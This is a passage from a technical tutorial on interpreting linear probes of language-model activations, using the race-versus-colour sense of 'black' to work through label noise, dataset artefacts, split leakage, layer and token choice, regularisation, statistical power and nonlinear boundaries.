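Label noise is a different problem, in which the text settles the sense but the recorded label is wrong. Suppose race and colour sentences are equally common and each label is wrong with probability ρ, regardless of the sentence's content. Let A be the probe's true accuracy, the share of sentences whose real sense it identifies.

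The probe matches the recorded label if both are right, which has probability A(1 − ρ), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − A)ρ. Adding these gives

measured accuracy = A(1 − ρ) + (1 − A)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)A.

A probe with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 68% when 30% of the labels are wrong, and 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 54.5% when 45% are wrong.

The same formula holds for AUC. Draw one sentence recorded as race and one recorded as colour. With probability (1 − ρ)² both labels are right, and the probe ranks the pair correctly with probability AUC. With probability ρ² both are wrong, and the ranking matches the labels with probability 1 − AUC. In the remaining cases, with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), the two sentences really have the same sense, so the ranking is a coin toss. The total is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)AUC. Subtracting 0.5 shows the effect more clearly:

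measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − 2ρ)(true AUC − 0.5).

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove a more general version in which the two classes can have different error rates. The factor is then 1 minus the share of wrong labels among the sentences labelled race, minus the share among those labelled colour. If 10% of the race labels and 40% of the colour labels are wrong, the excess over 0.5 halves.

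Label noise also makes a weak result harder to detect. With 100 test sentences, guessing typically gives an accuracy within 5 percentage points of 50%, so a score of 54.5% could easily be chance. With about 500 sentences, that score is two standard errors above chance. If a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, the number of sentences needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 6.25 when 30% of labels are wrong and 100 when 45% are.

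These formulas describe errors in the test labels, but errors in the training labels can also damage the probe. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) starts from the fact that if an activation comes from a race sentence with probability η, its recorded label is "race" with probability (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ. This is above one half exactly when η is, so the best possible boundary does not move.

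A linear probe may still miss that boundary. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof that any amount of random label noise can make logistic regression no better than guessing on some data sets that a flat boundary separates perfectly. The proof uses specially constructed data, so it does not show that this happens often. Van Rooyen and colleagues also show that linear classifiers are robust to this noise if they strongly penalise large weights or use the difference between class means.

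A few hundred test sentences with carefully checked labels help show why a probe scores poorly. If it scores 95% on these sentences and 68% on the rest of the test set, it learned the contrast and the other labels are unreliable. If it scores near 50% on both, researchers can retrain it with a stronger regularisation penalty before looking for other explanations.

### Why geometry does not escape label noise

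Class means come from the same labels, so errors affect them too. Write the true mean activations for race and colour as μ_R and μ_C. The sentences recorded as race are a mixture of the two senses, with mean (1 − ρ)μ_R + ρμ_C. The mean of those recorded as colour is ρμ_R + (1 − ρ)μ_C. Subtracting one from the other gives

measured difference = (1 − 2ρ)(μ_R − μ_C).

The probe's excess over chance shrinks by the same factor. Class separation falls even further, because mixing the senses also increases the spread within each recorded class. If s is the true separation, the measured separation along the line between the means is (1 − 2ρ)s/√(1 + ρ(1 − ρ)s²). The table applies these formulas to a probe with a true accuracy of 95% and, as a separate example, to two classes with a true separation of 4.

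| Share of wrong labels (ρ) | Measured accuracy | Remaining distance between means | Measured class separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 100% | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | 86% | 80% | 2.05 |
| 0.30 | 68% | 40% | 0.77 |
| 0.45 | 54.5% | 10% | 0.18 |

Label noise therefore cannot explain why a probe failed despite a large class separation if both measurements used the same labels. It could explain the result if, for example, the probe used a website's categories as labels and the geometric measurement used labels that a researcher had checked.

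Label noise affects subspace measures less predictably, because its effect depends on how many directions the researcher keeps. In the cross from the opening section, race sentences vary only horizontally and colour sentences only vertically. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the sentences labelled as race include some from the vertical arm, but most of their variation is still horizontal. A measure that keeps only each class's main direction would still give an overlap of 0 in a large sample. A measure that keeps two directions would give an overlap of 1, because both classes now fill the same plane.

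### Estimating the error rate

Researchers can estimate ρ by having two people label the same sentences independently. If each makes errors at rate ρ, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the expected disagreement is D = 2ρ(1 − ρ). Solving for ρ gives

ρ = (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2.

A disagreement rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%, and a disagreement rate of 42% implies an error rate of 30%. The estimate becomes unstable as disagreement approaches 50%. If two people disagree on 42% of 200 sentences, the sampling error on that figure is about 7 points either way, so the implied error rate could be from 23% to 43%.

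If both people make the same mistake, perhaps because the instructions were misleading, their labels agree and the method misses the error. If some sentences are ambiguous, disagreement over them inflates ρ even though nobody has made a mistake. Removing those sentences first makes the estimate easier to interpret.

When a template labels sentences automatically, its error rate may differ from a human reader's, and two readers are needed to separate the rates. The calculation doubles the agreement rate for each pair of labellers and subtracts 1. For example, the results might be 0.72 for the template and reader 1, 0.64 for the template and reader 2, and 0.72 for the two readers. If errors are independent, the template's error rate ρ satisfies (1 − 2ρ)² = 0.72 × 0.64 / 0.72 = 0.64, so ρ is 10%. Human checks are standard for generated sentences. *BLiMP* (2019), a grammar benchmark with 67 sets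 of 1,000 sentence pairs, generated its sentences and labels from linguists' templates, then validated the labels with crowd-sourced judgements.

### Artefacts that produce false success

Correct labels are not enough if another feature of the text matches them exactly. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* took its 250 examples of each reasoning type from a different benchmark, so each type had its own source. Probes for reasoning type and for source both reached 100% accuracy. The study then removed from the activations everything that could be linearly predicted from the source, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. This drop is the study's main evidence that the probe for reasoning type was detecting format.

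The subtraction alone cannot support that conclusion. Because source and reasoning type coincided, removing what the source predicted made the three class means practically equal, so a linear probe had almost no difference between the classes to use. The score would have dropped to chance even if the model represented the reasoning types separately. The study acknowledges that the method may have removed genuine signal. Its results show that this data set cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A race-versus-colour data set that took its race sentences from news reports and its colour sentences from shopping sites would have the same flaw, and no later correction could fix it.

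Templates can also create differences that ordinary text does not contain. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial terms into templates, such as a definition of a cartoonist's job, and had language models classify the sentiment. Many of the models misread positive or neutral text as negative more often when it was about white people than they did for the average group.

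Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects real hostility. They suggest that writers often state a person's race when the person is not white and leave it out otherwise, so a phrase such as "a White CEO" is unusual in the training data. They have not confirmed this, and doing so would probably require training a model from scratch on consistently labelled text. They propose comparing marked and unmarked versions of the same text, such as "a White CEO" and "a CEO".

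In the sense contrast, sentences using "white" as a race may be odd in a way that the other three cells of the crossed design are not. A probe could then detect unusual phrasing instead of race. One way to check for this is to compare the sentences' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) used a version of perplexity to classify templates as common or rare, then put two common templates and one rare one on each side of its split. A data set for the sense contrast could similarly balance perplexity across all four cells.

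Names, dialects and explicit statements of race each introduce differences other than race, so the group contrast also needs care. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (2026) recommends using several realistic cues for each group and explicitly controlling for confounding features.

A bag-of-words baseline is a classifier that receives only the words in each text, without their order or any activations, so it shows how much of a probe's success could come from vocabulary alone. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* used one on 903 generated prompts about high-stakes decisions. Each prompt mentioned demographic information either as an incidental detail or as something subtly relevant to the decision. The probe reached an AUC of 0.93, the bag-of-words baseline 0.82, and classifiers using standard sentence embeddings 0.71 to 0.72. The 0.11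 gap between the probe and the bag-of-words baseline is a fairer measure of what the activations added than the probe's margin over chance.

The same study trained its probes on prompts from one generator and tested them on prompts from another. This rules out success based on one generator's stock phrases, but not on patterns that both generators share.

In the crossed table, a bag-of-words classifier would score 100% using only the words "ancestry" and "bicycle". A probe restricted to the final word could also rely on these cues. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found that every word or digit the study varied in a maths question left a detectable trace in the activation at the end of the prompt. In one model, a probe that compared matched prompts identified a colour word in an irrelevant sentence 99% to 100% of the time. A data set for the sense contrast therefore needs many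 cues for each sense, with some reserved for testing. If the probe succeeds with "surname" and "raincoat" after training on "ancestry" and "bicycle", it has learned more than the two training words.

Attempts to remove one artefact can introduce another. Some of Devbunova's rewritten requests contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the misleading probe classified as test questions from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers had partly hidden the probe's dependence on format.

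### How splitting a pair can push a probe below 50%

Because matched sentences differ in little besides the sense, they are useful for controlling artefacts but risky to divide at random. Suppose each activation has two coordinates, a horizontal one that depends on the template and a vertical one that depends on the sense.

| Sentence | Template coordinate | Sense coordinate | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
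| Form template, race | 5 | 0.5 | Training |
| Form template, colour | 5 | −0.5 | Test |
| Shop template, race | −5 | 0.5 | Test |
| Shop template, colour | −5 | −0.5 | Training |

The sense coordinate separates race from colour perfectly. But the two training sentences differ by 10 on the template coordinate and by only 1 on the sense coordinate, so a linear probe that uses the difference between them as its weights gives the template ten times as much weight. In effect, it classifies the form template as race and the shop template as colour. The test sentences have the opposite pairing, so the probe gets both wrong and its accuracy is 0%. The form sentence about colour scores 5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5, which the probe classifies as race, and the shop sentence about race scores −49.5, which it classifies as colour.

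If we train the probe on both form sentences and test it on both shop sentences, the template coordinate is constant in training, so the probe can use only the sense coordinate, and it scores 100%.

Yen (2026) reports this fault in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. Each pair of training prompts had one prompt whose supplied text conflicted with the correct answer and one whose text did not. When a random split separated members of the same pair, a probe at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.4% on held-out examples. Keeping the pairs together raised the score to 56%.

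A score far below 50% is at least a sign that something is wrong. It is more dangerous when dividing pairs between the training and test sets lowers a probe's score from 65% to about 50%, because a researcher could easily conclude that the activations contain no information about the label.

Related examples with the same label cause the opposite error. If paraphrases of one race sentence appear on both sides of the split, the probe can label the test paraphrases correctly because they resemble the training ones. *Evaluation of Task fMRI Decoding With Deep Learning* reports the same effect in brain scans, where the related examples are scans of the same person. A penalised logistic regression scored 51.1%, indistinguishable from chance, on people who were not in the training set, and 72.0% when a random split put scans from the same people in both the training and test sets.

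Errors in preparing the text can also make a model appear to lack information. Yen found that one processing step had inserted the start-of-text marker twice for a Mistral model. With the duplicate marker, the probe's AUC was 0.534, within the range of chance. Correcting the error changed both the AUC and the layer the procedure selected. Printing the exact tokens for a few sentences takes a minute and would reveal the problem.

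### Grouped splits and unseen templates

A grouped split keeps related sentences together in either the training set or the test set. For the crossed design, researchers divide the templates into five parts, keeping each template's four sentences together. They train the probe on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. The classes stay balanced because each template contributes two race and two colour sentences.

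*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) used this kind of split for speech recordings, keeping each speaker's recordings in a single part for most of its classification tasks. It also fixed the splits before comparing the model's layers. Otherwise, one layer might outscore another only because it had easier test examples.

The number of templates limits what a score can show. Forty templates with four sentences each give 160 sentences, but if the probe tends to fail on all four sentences from a template together, the score is little more precise than one from forty independent sentences. A test set with only three templates, as in the bias study that balanced common and rare ones, provides only weak evidence about templates in general.

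Testing on unseen templates is the right way to check whether the sense is readable in new text, but failing the test does not show that the sense is absent. In a study of maths questions, for example, Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in the last digit of one number, then tested whether that digit could be read from the activation at the end of the prompt. A standard linear probe, tested on unseen question templates, was right only 12% to 27% of the time across four models, when guessing would give 10%.

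Merin then subtracted the average activation of each set of ten copies, which removed what the copies had in common. On the same kind of unseen templates, the probe now averaged 79% to 88% in three of the models and scored 92% to 97% in the fourth. The activations had encoded the digit before the subtraction, but its effect was small compared with the differences between questions. Even with more training data, about 45,000 questions, the best standard probe reached only 52%.

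The equivalent step for race and colour is to subtract each template's average representation before training and testing the probe. Computing that average requires every version of the template, so the adjusted probe cannot classify a new sentence without its other versions. If the ordinary probe scores near chance and the adjusted one succeeds, changing the sense shifts the model's representation in a consistent direction, but differences between templates prevent the ordinary probe from detecting this shift in a single sentence.

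## Reading a linear probe that scores near chance

If a linear probe for the sense contrast reaches an AUC of 0.55 on held-out sentences, and the labels and split are sound, the activations may contain nothing about the sense that a linear probe can use. A fault in the fit could also produce this score, as could a test set that is too small or contains too little evidence of the sense.

### The wrong token

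A probe can read the wrong activation without causing an error message. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. Some tokenisers represent the same word differently depending on where it occurs, so a program that searches the tokens for "black" can miss it. The toolkit finds the word's character positions in the original text and matches them to a token. Printing the selected token for a few dozen sentences shows whether the match worked.

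A token's position also determines how much context its activation can reflect. *Monkey Jump* (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify a prompt's task from activations at a single layer. Accuracy was 47–57% at the thirtieth token from the end and 82–90% at the last token.

If the cue comes after "black" and the researcher cannot rewrite the sentence, repeating the sentence may help. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) gave Mistral-7B each text twice and took the activations from the second copy, after the model had processed the whole text once. The opening words of the second copy carried information about how the text ended, which the opening words of a single copy cannot carry. A probe that succeeds only on the second copy shows that the model can work out the sense of "black", but not that it does so on a single reading.

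### The wrong layer

Scott and colleagues measured the distance between an ambiguous word's activations in two contexts, at every layer of three left-to-right models. The distance grew through the early and middle layers, then fell partway back in the late ones. The late activations still controlled the output, because when the researchers swapped them between contexts, the predicted tokens matched those of the other context almost 95% of the time. The models therefore still distinguished the two contexts in the late layers, even though the distance had shrunk.

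A readout can follow the same pattern. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tried to identify answers that Gemma-2-9B was concealing. In the early layers, the recognition score was no higher than for questions the model could not answer. It rose to 0.85 at layer 24 of 43, then fell back towards its starting level in the late layers.

Hai and Li found a different pattern when they scanned every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, using sets in which 30% of the sentences named a demographic group. The best layer was never the last, and in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute it was layer 1 or 2. They say this is because the evidence is a single word, such as "Black", which early layers represent most directly. Whether "black" refers to race or colour depends on the surrounding words, so their result is a poor guide to the best layer for telling the two senses apart.

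Scanning every layer avoids having to guess which one to probe, but reporting the highest test score overstates the probe's performance. If 32 layers contained no information and their scores varied independently, the highest AUC on 50 race and 50 colour sentences would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real effect is smaller. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised AUC by 0.040 on average for tabular data. Researchers should choose the layer on separate validation sentences, then use the test sentences once.

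### Averaging over the sentence

Averaging weakens a signal that is present in only a few tokens. Suppose a sentence has 16 tokens with the same spread, and only "black" differs between the senses, with class means 4 standard deviations apart. Averaging divides the difference between the class means by 16. If the tokens vary independently, it also divides the spread by 4, which leaves a separation of 1 standard deviation and a best possible AUC of 0.76. If the tokens vary together, perhaps because the template shifts them all, the spread does not shrink, so the separation falls to 0.25 and the best possible AUC to 0.57.

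*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared alternatives to averaging across tokens on three classification tasks about environmental, social and governance topics. The last token worked best for the environmental task, while taking each coordinate's largest value across all tokens worked best for the other two. *PoolBench* (2026) defines further options, such as weighting tokens by the attention they receive. For the sense contrast, comparing the target word, the last token and the average on validation sentences would show whether averaging hides the signal.

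### Scaling and regularisation

Activation coordinates can differ enormously in size. Since logistic regression usually penalises large weights, it can neglect a useful coordinate whose values are small.

For example, suppose one coordinate averages 0.01 for race and −0.01 for colour, with a spread of 0.005, so its class separation is 4. Another has a spread of 100 and no relation to the label. With 100 training sentences and a common default penalty, the useful coordinate gets a weight of about 0.5, although confident classification would require a weight in the hundreds. By chance, the useless coordinate typically gets a weight of about 0.002, positive or negative. The useful coordinate then changes the weighted sum by only 0.01 between the classes, while the useless one makes it vary by about 0.2, so the held-out AUC is about 0.51.

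The remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training sentences. In the example, this raises the AUC above 0.99. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* reports that standardising raised its recognition score on Gemma-3 from 0.389 to 0.735, because a few very large coordinates had dominated the raw readout. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports that without standardising, probe accuracy reflected the scale of the activations more than the information in them.

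Standardising cannot create a linear boundary where none existed. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that a linear probe could achieve the same rescaling by changing its weights and constant. If the score jumps after standardising, the information was already linearly readable and the earlier probe was poorly fitted.

The strength of the penalty also needs tuning. Software often expresses it as C, where a smaller value means a stronger penalty. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of brain recordings, tried seven values from 0.0001 to 100 and chose among them by validation AUC. All 840 fits converged, meaning that further steps would barely change the weights, but 45 of the 120 selected values of C lay at one end of the range. A better value may lie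 outside the range, so a researcher who sees this should widen it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) searched from 0.001 to 10,000.

Comparing the training and held-out scores helps locate the problem. An AUC near 1 in training and near 0.5 on held-out sentences suggests that the probe has fitted chance patterns in the training sentences, so a stronger penalty may help. If the training score is also near 0.5, fitting may have stopped too early, or the class means may almost coincide, as they do in the cross.

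### Unequal classes

When 95 of 100 sentences use the colour sense, a probe that labels every sentence "colour" is 95% accurate. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the accuracies for the two classes, which gives 50% here. But a useful probe can also score near 50% if its cut-off is too high. It may give most race sentences higher sums than most colour sentences, yet still label nearly every sentence "colour".

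AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so a high AUC alongside an average accuracy of 50% indicates that the cut-off is badly placed. Choosing a new cut-off using validation sentences, or giving race sentences more weight in training, usually corrects this.

### A control that should succeed

Running the same code on an easy label, such as whether the target word is "black" or "white", tests the whole procedure. If the probe can't recover this label from the word's own activation, the code is probably wrong.

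A probe that passes the test may still miss something subtler. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of responses to emotional sound, obtained a clean null result while its positive controls succeeded. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual, so the null result was uninformative about individuals.

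### How far AUC moves by chance

If a probe's sums have no relation to the labels, every ordering of the race and colour sentences is equally likely. The AUC then averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋)),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of held-out race and colour sentences. This describes the null distribution, the range of scores that arises when there is nothing to find.

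With 50 sentences of each kind, σ₀ = √(101/30,000) = 0.058. An AUC of 0.55 is less than one standard deviation above 0.5, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in five. The table shows the score needed for a 5% false-positive rate, which is the chance of detecting a signal when none exists. The last column is for cross-validation and uses a correction explained below.

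| Race and colour sentences | σ₀ | AUC needed, separate test set | AUC needed, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 0.097 | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.058 | 0.595 | 0.634 |
| 200 and 200 | 0.029 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.018 | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The first two rows both use 100 sentences, but unequal classes make the score much less precise. All these figures are calculated as if the sentences were independent. Several sentences from one template provide less information than the same number of independent sentences, so the real thresholds are higher.

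A score above the threshold is evidence of a signal, but a score below it may only mean that the test had too little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a signal of a given size. A test with equally sized classes and a separate test set needs about 825 sentences for 80% power to detect a true AUC of 0.55.

### Why cross-validation needs a wider range

The rotating grouped split is a form of cross-validation, so every sentence helps to train the probes that score the other parts of the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani explain in *Cross-validation* (2021) that this makes the scores from different parts correlated, so the usual estimate of their variance is too small.

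In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) found in simulations with 100 examples that cross-validated accuracy was often wrong by about 10 percentage points in either direction, compared with 7 for an ideal set of independent tests. He also used brain scans of someone viewing faces and places, and reversed the labels in every other session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. Almost 50 standard variants of the analysis scored between 44% and 52% when run on all 12 sessions, but some reached 71% when run on only four.

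Estimating uncertainty from the variation between the parts is common but unreliable. Roth found that 95% confidence intervals calculated this way across 2,047 data sets contained the true value only 55% of the time.

Hai and Li tested their procedure on random numbers with no relation to the labels. Cross-validation made the standard deviation of AUC 1.17 to 1.31 times as large as σ₀, and a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 6.7% to 11%. Repeating the cross-validation with five random splits and treating the results as independent raised the rate to 22–32%, because every split reused the same sentences. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* also warns against treating repeated tests on brain scans as independent.

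Hai and Li therefore multiplied σ₀ by 1.4, which lowered the false-positive rate to between 1.7% and 4.1%. When they drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so that some appeared twice, even the corrected test gave false positives 12% of the time.

The 1.4 comes from one procedure and may not suit another, but a permutation test doesn't need it. Researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the analysis, and record the AUC, perhaps a thousand times. The real score counts as a detection if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) stresses that each repetition must retrain the classifier, since shuffling only the test labels leaves out the variation from training. In the crossed design, the shuffle should swap the labels "race" and "colour" throughout randomly chosen templates, which keeps each template balanced.

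### When most sentences carry no evidence

Even a very large test set cannot give a high AUC if most of the sentences contain nothing that bears on the label. Hai and Li model this with the marked share α, the fraction of sentences that carry any evidence of the label. They make three assumptions:

- A sentence is equally likely to be marked whichever label it has.
- The marked activations form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, with class separation s.
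- The unmarked activations form a third cloud of that shape, midway between the other two, and their labels are random.

The best possible AUC follows from drawing one sentence of each label. Both are marked with probability α², and the best probe then ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). Exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1 − α). The distance between the relevant centres is then only half as large, so the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)). Neither is marked with probability (1 − α)², and the ranking is a coin toss. Adding the three cases gives

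best AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

With a marked share of 0.3 and a separation of 2, this is 0.65. When the separation is very large, the probe ranks every pair correctly unless both sentences are unmarked, and the formula becomes

best AUC = 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2.

This gives 0.755 for a marked share of 0.3 and 0.549 for a marked share of 0.05. In the second case, the probe would score about 0.55 even if the model separated the marked sentences perfectly.

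### The smallest marked share a test can detect

Combining this limit with the null distribution shows which tests are worth running. For a false-positive rate of 5% and 80% power, the best AUC must exceed 0.5 by at least 2.49σ₀. The number 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, which sets the false-positive rate, and 0.84, which sets the power. When the signal is weak and the classes are equal, Hai and Li's threshold for the marked share is approximately

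α* = 2.05 × 2.49/(s√n),

where n is the total number of held-out sentences. With a separation of 2 and 300 sentences, α* is about 0.15. Halving the detectable share requires four times as many sentences.

Once the separation exceeds about 6, the smallest marked share a test can detect depends almost entirely on the number of sentences. It is about 16% with 100 sentences, 9% with 300, and just under 5% with 1,000. These figures assume the best possible probe. When Hai and Li trained probes on simulated data, the marked share had to be 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold for the probes to detect the signal half the time, because they also had to learn the right direction from limited data.

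### Race probes on fully and partly marked text

Hai and Li tested these predictions for gender, race, religion and age on BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2. They put phrases such as "White person" and "Black person" into 340 contexts about jobs, traits and activities, giving 680 marked sentences per attribute. The unmarked sentences used "person" or "individual" in the same contexts and received random labels. The probes used standardised activations from the middle layer, averaged over each sentence.

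When every sentence was marked, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUC of 1.000. With 300 sentences and a marked share of 0.3, the AUC for race ranged from 0.698 in BERT-base to 0.729 in GPT-2 XL, against a predicted maximum of 0.755. Across nine marked shares, the typical prediction error was 0.015.

This agreement reveals little about how language models represent race. The researchers diluted the data themselves by giving random labels to the unmarked sentences, which would lower the score for any model. The separations were also so large, at 8 or more, that the predicted curve was nearly the same for every model. The experiments do confirm the arithmetic and show how far trained probes fall short of the maximum.

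The assumption that unmarked sentences lie midway between the groups may not hold. For race in GPT-2 Large, the unmarked sentences were 9.3 units from the midpoint and the group means were 12.1 units from it, so a sentence about a "person" was much closer to one group than to the other. The published figures don't show which group. If it was the white group, that would fit the suggestion by Kohankhaki and colleagues that writers often leave a person's race unstated when the person is white. This off-centre position barely changes the predicted AUC, because the unmarked sentences are still far enough from both groups for a probe to tell them apart.

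### Stereotypes in unmarked text

Outside controlled experiments, the labels of sentences without explicit markers are not random. Hai and Li examined this for gender, using 160 unmarked sentences about 16 occupations that men or women dominate. They trained probes only on explicit gender terms, and these probes distinguished male-dominated from female-dominated occupations in the unmarked sentences with an AUC between 0.688 and 0.873.

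Sixteen occupations are a small sample, even with ten sentences about each. If sentences about the same occupation tend to receive similar scores, the null standard deviation for nine male-dominated and seven female-dominated occupations is about 0.15. The highest score is still 2.5 standard deviations above chance, but the lowest is only 1.25. Probes trained on the unmarked sentences reached 1.000, but the training and test sets could contain sentences about the same occupation in different templates, so those probes may have learned only which occupations belonged to each class.

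When Hai and Li made the labels of unmarked sentences follow the stereotype three times out of four, the AUC levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 as the marked share shrank, instead of falling towards 0.5. Counting explicit markers therefore understates the evidence in a text whose labels follow stereotypes. They did not run this test for race, where names or places might have a similar effect.

### How far the results apply to race and colour

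The race experiments test a group contrast, so they do not show whether a model separates the racial sense of "black" from the colour. The models are also a narrow sample. BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, and the only newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small by current standards.

The formula for the marked share is still useful for the sense contrast if researchers label web sentences by source, because many of those sentences may not make the sense clear. In a purpose-built crossed data set, every sentence contains a cue, so the marked share is 1 and a shortage of marked sentences can't explain a low score. With 50 held-out sentences of each kind, the best possible probe would have 80% power to detect any class separation above about 0.52.

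Whether an ordinary probe comes close to the best possible one depends on its training. Hai and Li prove an upper bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between training and held-out performance. The bound halves when the training set quadruples, but the measured gaps in AUC shrank far more slowly. At their typical rate, quadrupling the data reduced the gap by only about 12%, and halving the gap would take more than 2,000 times as much data.

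This does not contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed limit on the size of the weights. The probes used a weak penalty (C = 1) and fitted their training sentences almost perfectly at every sample size. With a stronger penalty (C = 0.01), the gap shrank faster, though still more slowly than the bound. Collecting more sentences may therefore do little to improve a poorly regularised probe, even though a larger test set makes its score more precise.

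### Reporting "underpowered" instead of "absent"

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no benefit. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a 1978 review of 71 trials described as negative. Only 6% of them had at least a 90% chance of detecting a 25% improvement. The guide reserves "negative" for results that rule out any effect large enough to matter. A result is inconclusive if the data neither rule out such an effect nor show that one exists.

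The same rule works for probes. Before testing, researchers choose the smallest AUC that would matter, such as 0.60. They then calculate a range of 1.645σ₀ on either side of the measured score. If they followed Hai and Li's cross-validation procedure, they replace σ₀ with 1.4σ₀. This range is a good approximation for scores near 0.5.

| Measured AUC | Race and colour sentences | Range | What to report |
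|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50 and 50 | 0.45–0.65 | Underpowered |
| 0.52 | 500 and 500 | 0.49–0.55 | No linear signal of 0.60 or more for this probe |
| 0.55 | 500 and 500 | 0.52–0.58 | A linear signal, but weaker than 0.60 |

The range covers only uncertainty about the test score, so a probe with too little training data could still miss a real signal. Researchers can test for this by shuffling the labels, planting a signal by shifting the activations now labelled "race" by a known amount, and repeating the whole analysis many times. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* recommends basing such calculations on the variation in the actual measurements, because sample sizes calculated from an assumed effect size can be wrong by a factor of ten. If the procedure often misses a planted signal large enough to matter, the result is best described as "underpowered", even if the range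 is narrow.

Even a well-powered null result applies only to what the researchers tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which sets standards of evidence for claims about how models work, allows a negative result to support only the verdict "not established". For race and colour, the report should name the model, layer, token, type of probe and set of sentences, and state the weakest signal the test would usually have detected.

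## Nonlinear probes and the control of their capacity

Even if a well-powered linear probe finds nothing, the activations may still separate race from colour along a curved boundary. A nonlinear probe could find that boundary, but a high score would need more checking because the probe is more flexible.

### When "black" and "white" shift in opposite directions

Suppose two coordinates of the activation at the target word matter. The horizontal one identifies the word, and the vertical one changes with the word's sense. The racial sense moves "black" up but "white" down.

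| Word and sense | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| "black", race | 1 | 1 |
| "white", race | −1 | −1 |
| "black", colour | 1 | −1 |
| "white", colour | −1 | 1 |

The points form a square in an XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, with race at two opposite corners and colour at the other two. The label depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign, so neither coordinate alone predicts it.

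No straight line classifies all four corners correctly. A linear probe's scores for the two race corners add up to twice its constant term, and so do its scores for the two colour corners. A perfect probe would need the first total to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because the two totals are equal.

A line placed by hand can get three of the four corners right. If it predicts race whenever the coordinates add up to more than 1, it gets only the racial sense of "white" wrong. Logistic regression does not find this line because both class means lie at the centre of the square. The fitted weights go to zero, as they did for the cross, and every sentence gets a 50% probability of being about race. The AUC is 0.5 for any weights, including those of the hand-placed line, because the two sums for each class lie equally far above and below the constant.

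A network with two hidden units can classify all four corners correctly. One unit outputs the sum of the coordinates if it is positive and zero otherwise. The other does the same with the sign of the sum reversed. Their outputs add up to 2 for the race corners and 0 for the colour corners, so a cut-off of 1 separates the two senses.

Training a separate linear probe for each word also works, since race is always up for "black" and always down for "white". On real activations, this needs far fewer weights than a network, although each probe gets only half the data. A probe trained on "black" and tested on "white" scores 0%, which also reveals the pattern.

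The linear probe stays at chance only if the two shifts are almost equal, at least when the spread around each corner is small. If the sense moves "black" by 1 in either direction but "white" by only 0.6, the class means no longer coincide, and a linear probe fitted to tightly clustered sentences reaches an AUC of 0.75.

### A ring around a centre

A curved boundary is also necessary when one class surrounds the other. Colour sentences might form a tight cluster, with race sentences about censuses, family history and politics lying in different directions around it. If the race sentences are spread evenly around the cluster, the two classes have the same mean and logistic regression again ends with zero weights.

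A line just beside the central cluster puts all the colour sentences on one side and nearly half the race sentences on the other, so it can reach almost 75% accuracy with classes of equal size. The AUC is still 0.5, because half the ring scores higher than the centre and half scores lower.

Distance from the centre separates the classes completely. A probe can use this distance if researchers append the square of each coordinate to the activation, since a weighted sum of squares can measure distance. A kernel classifier reaches a similar boundary by comparing each new activation with the training examples and giving the closest ones the most influence.

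### What equal class means rule out

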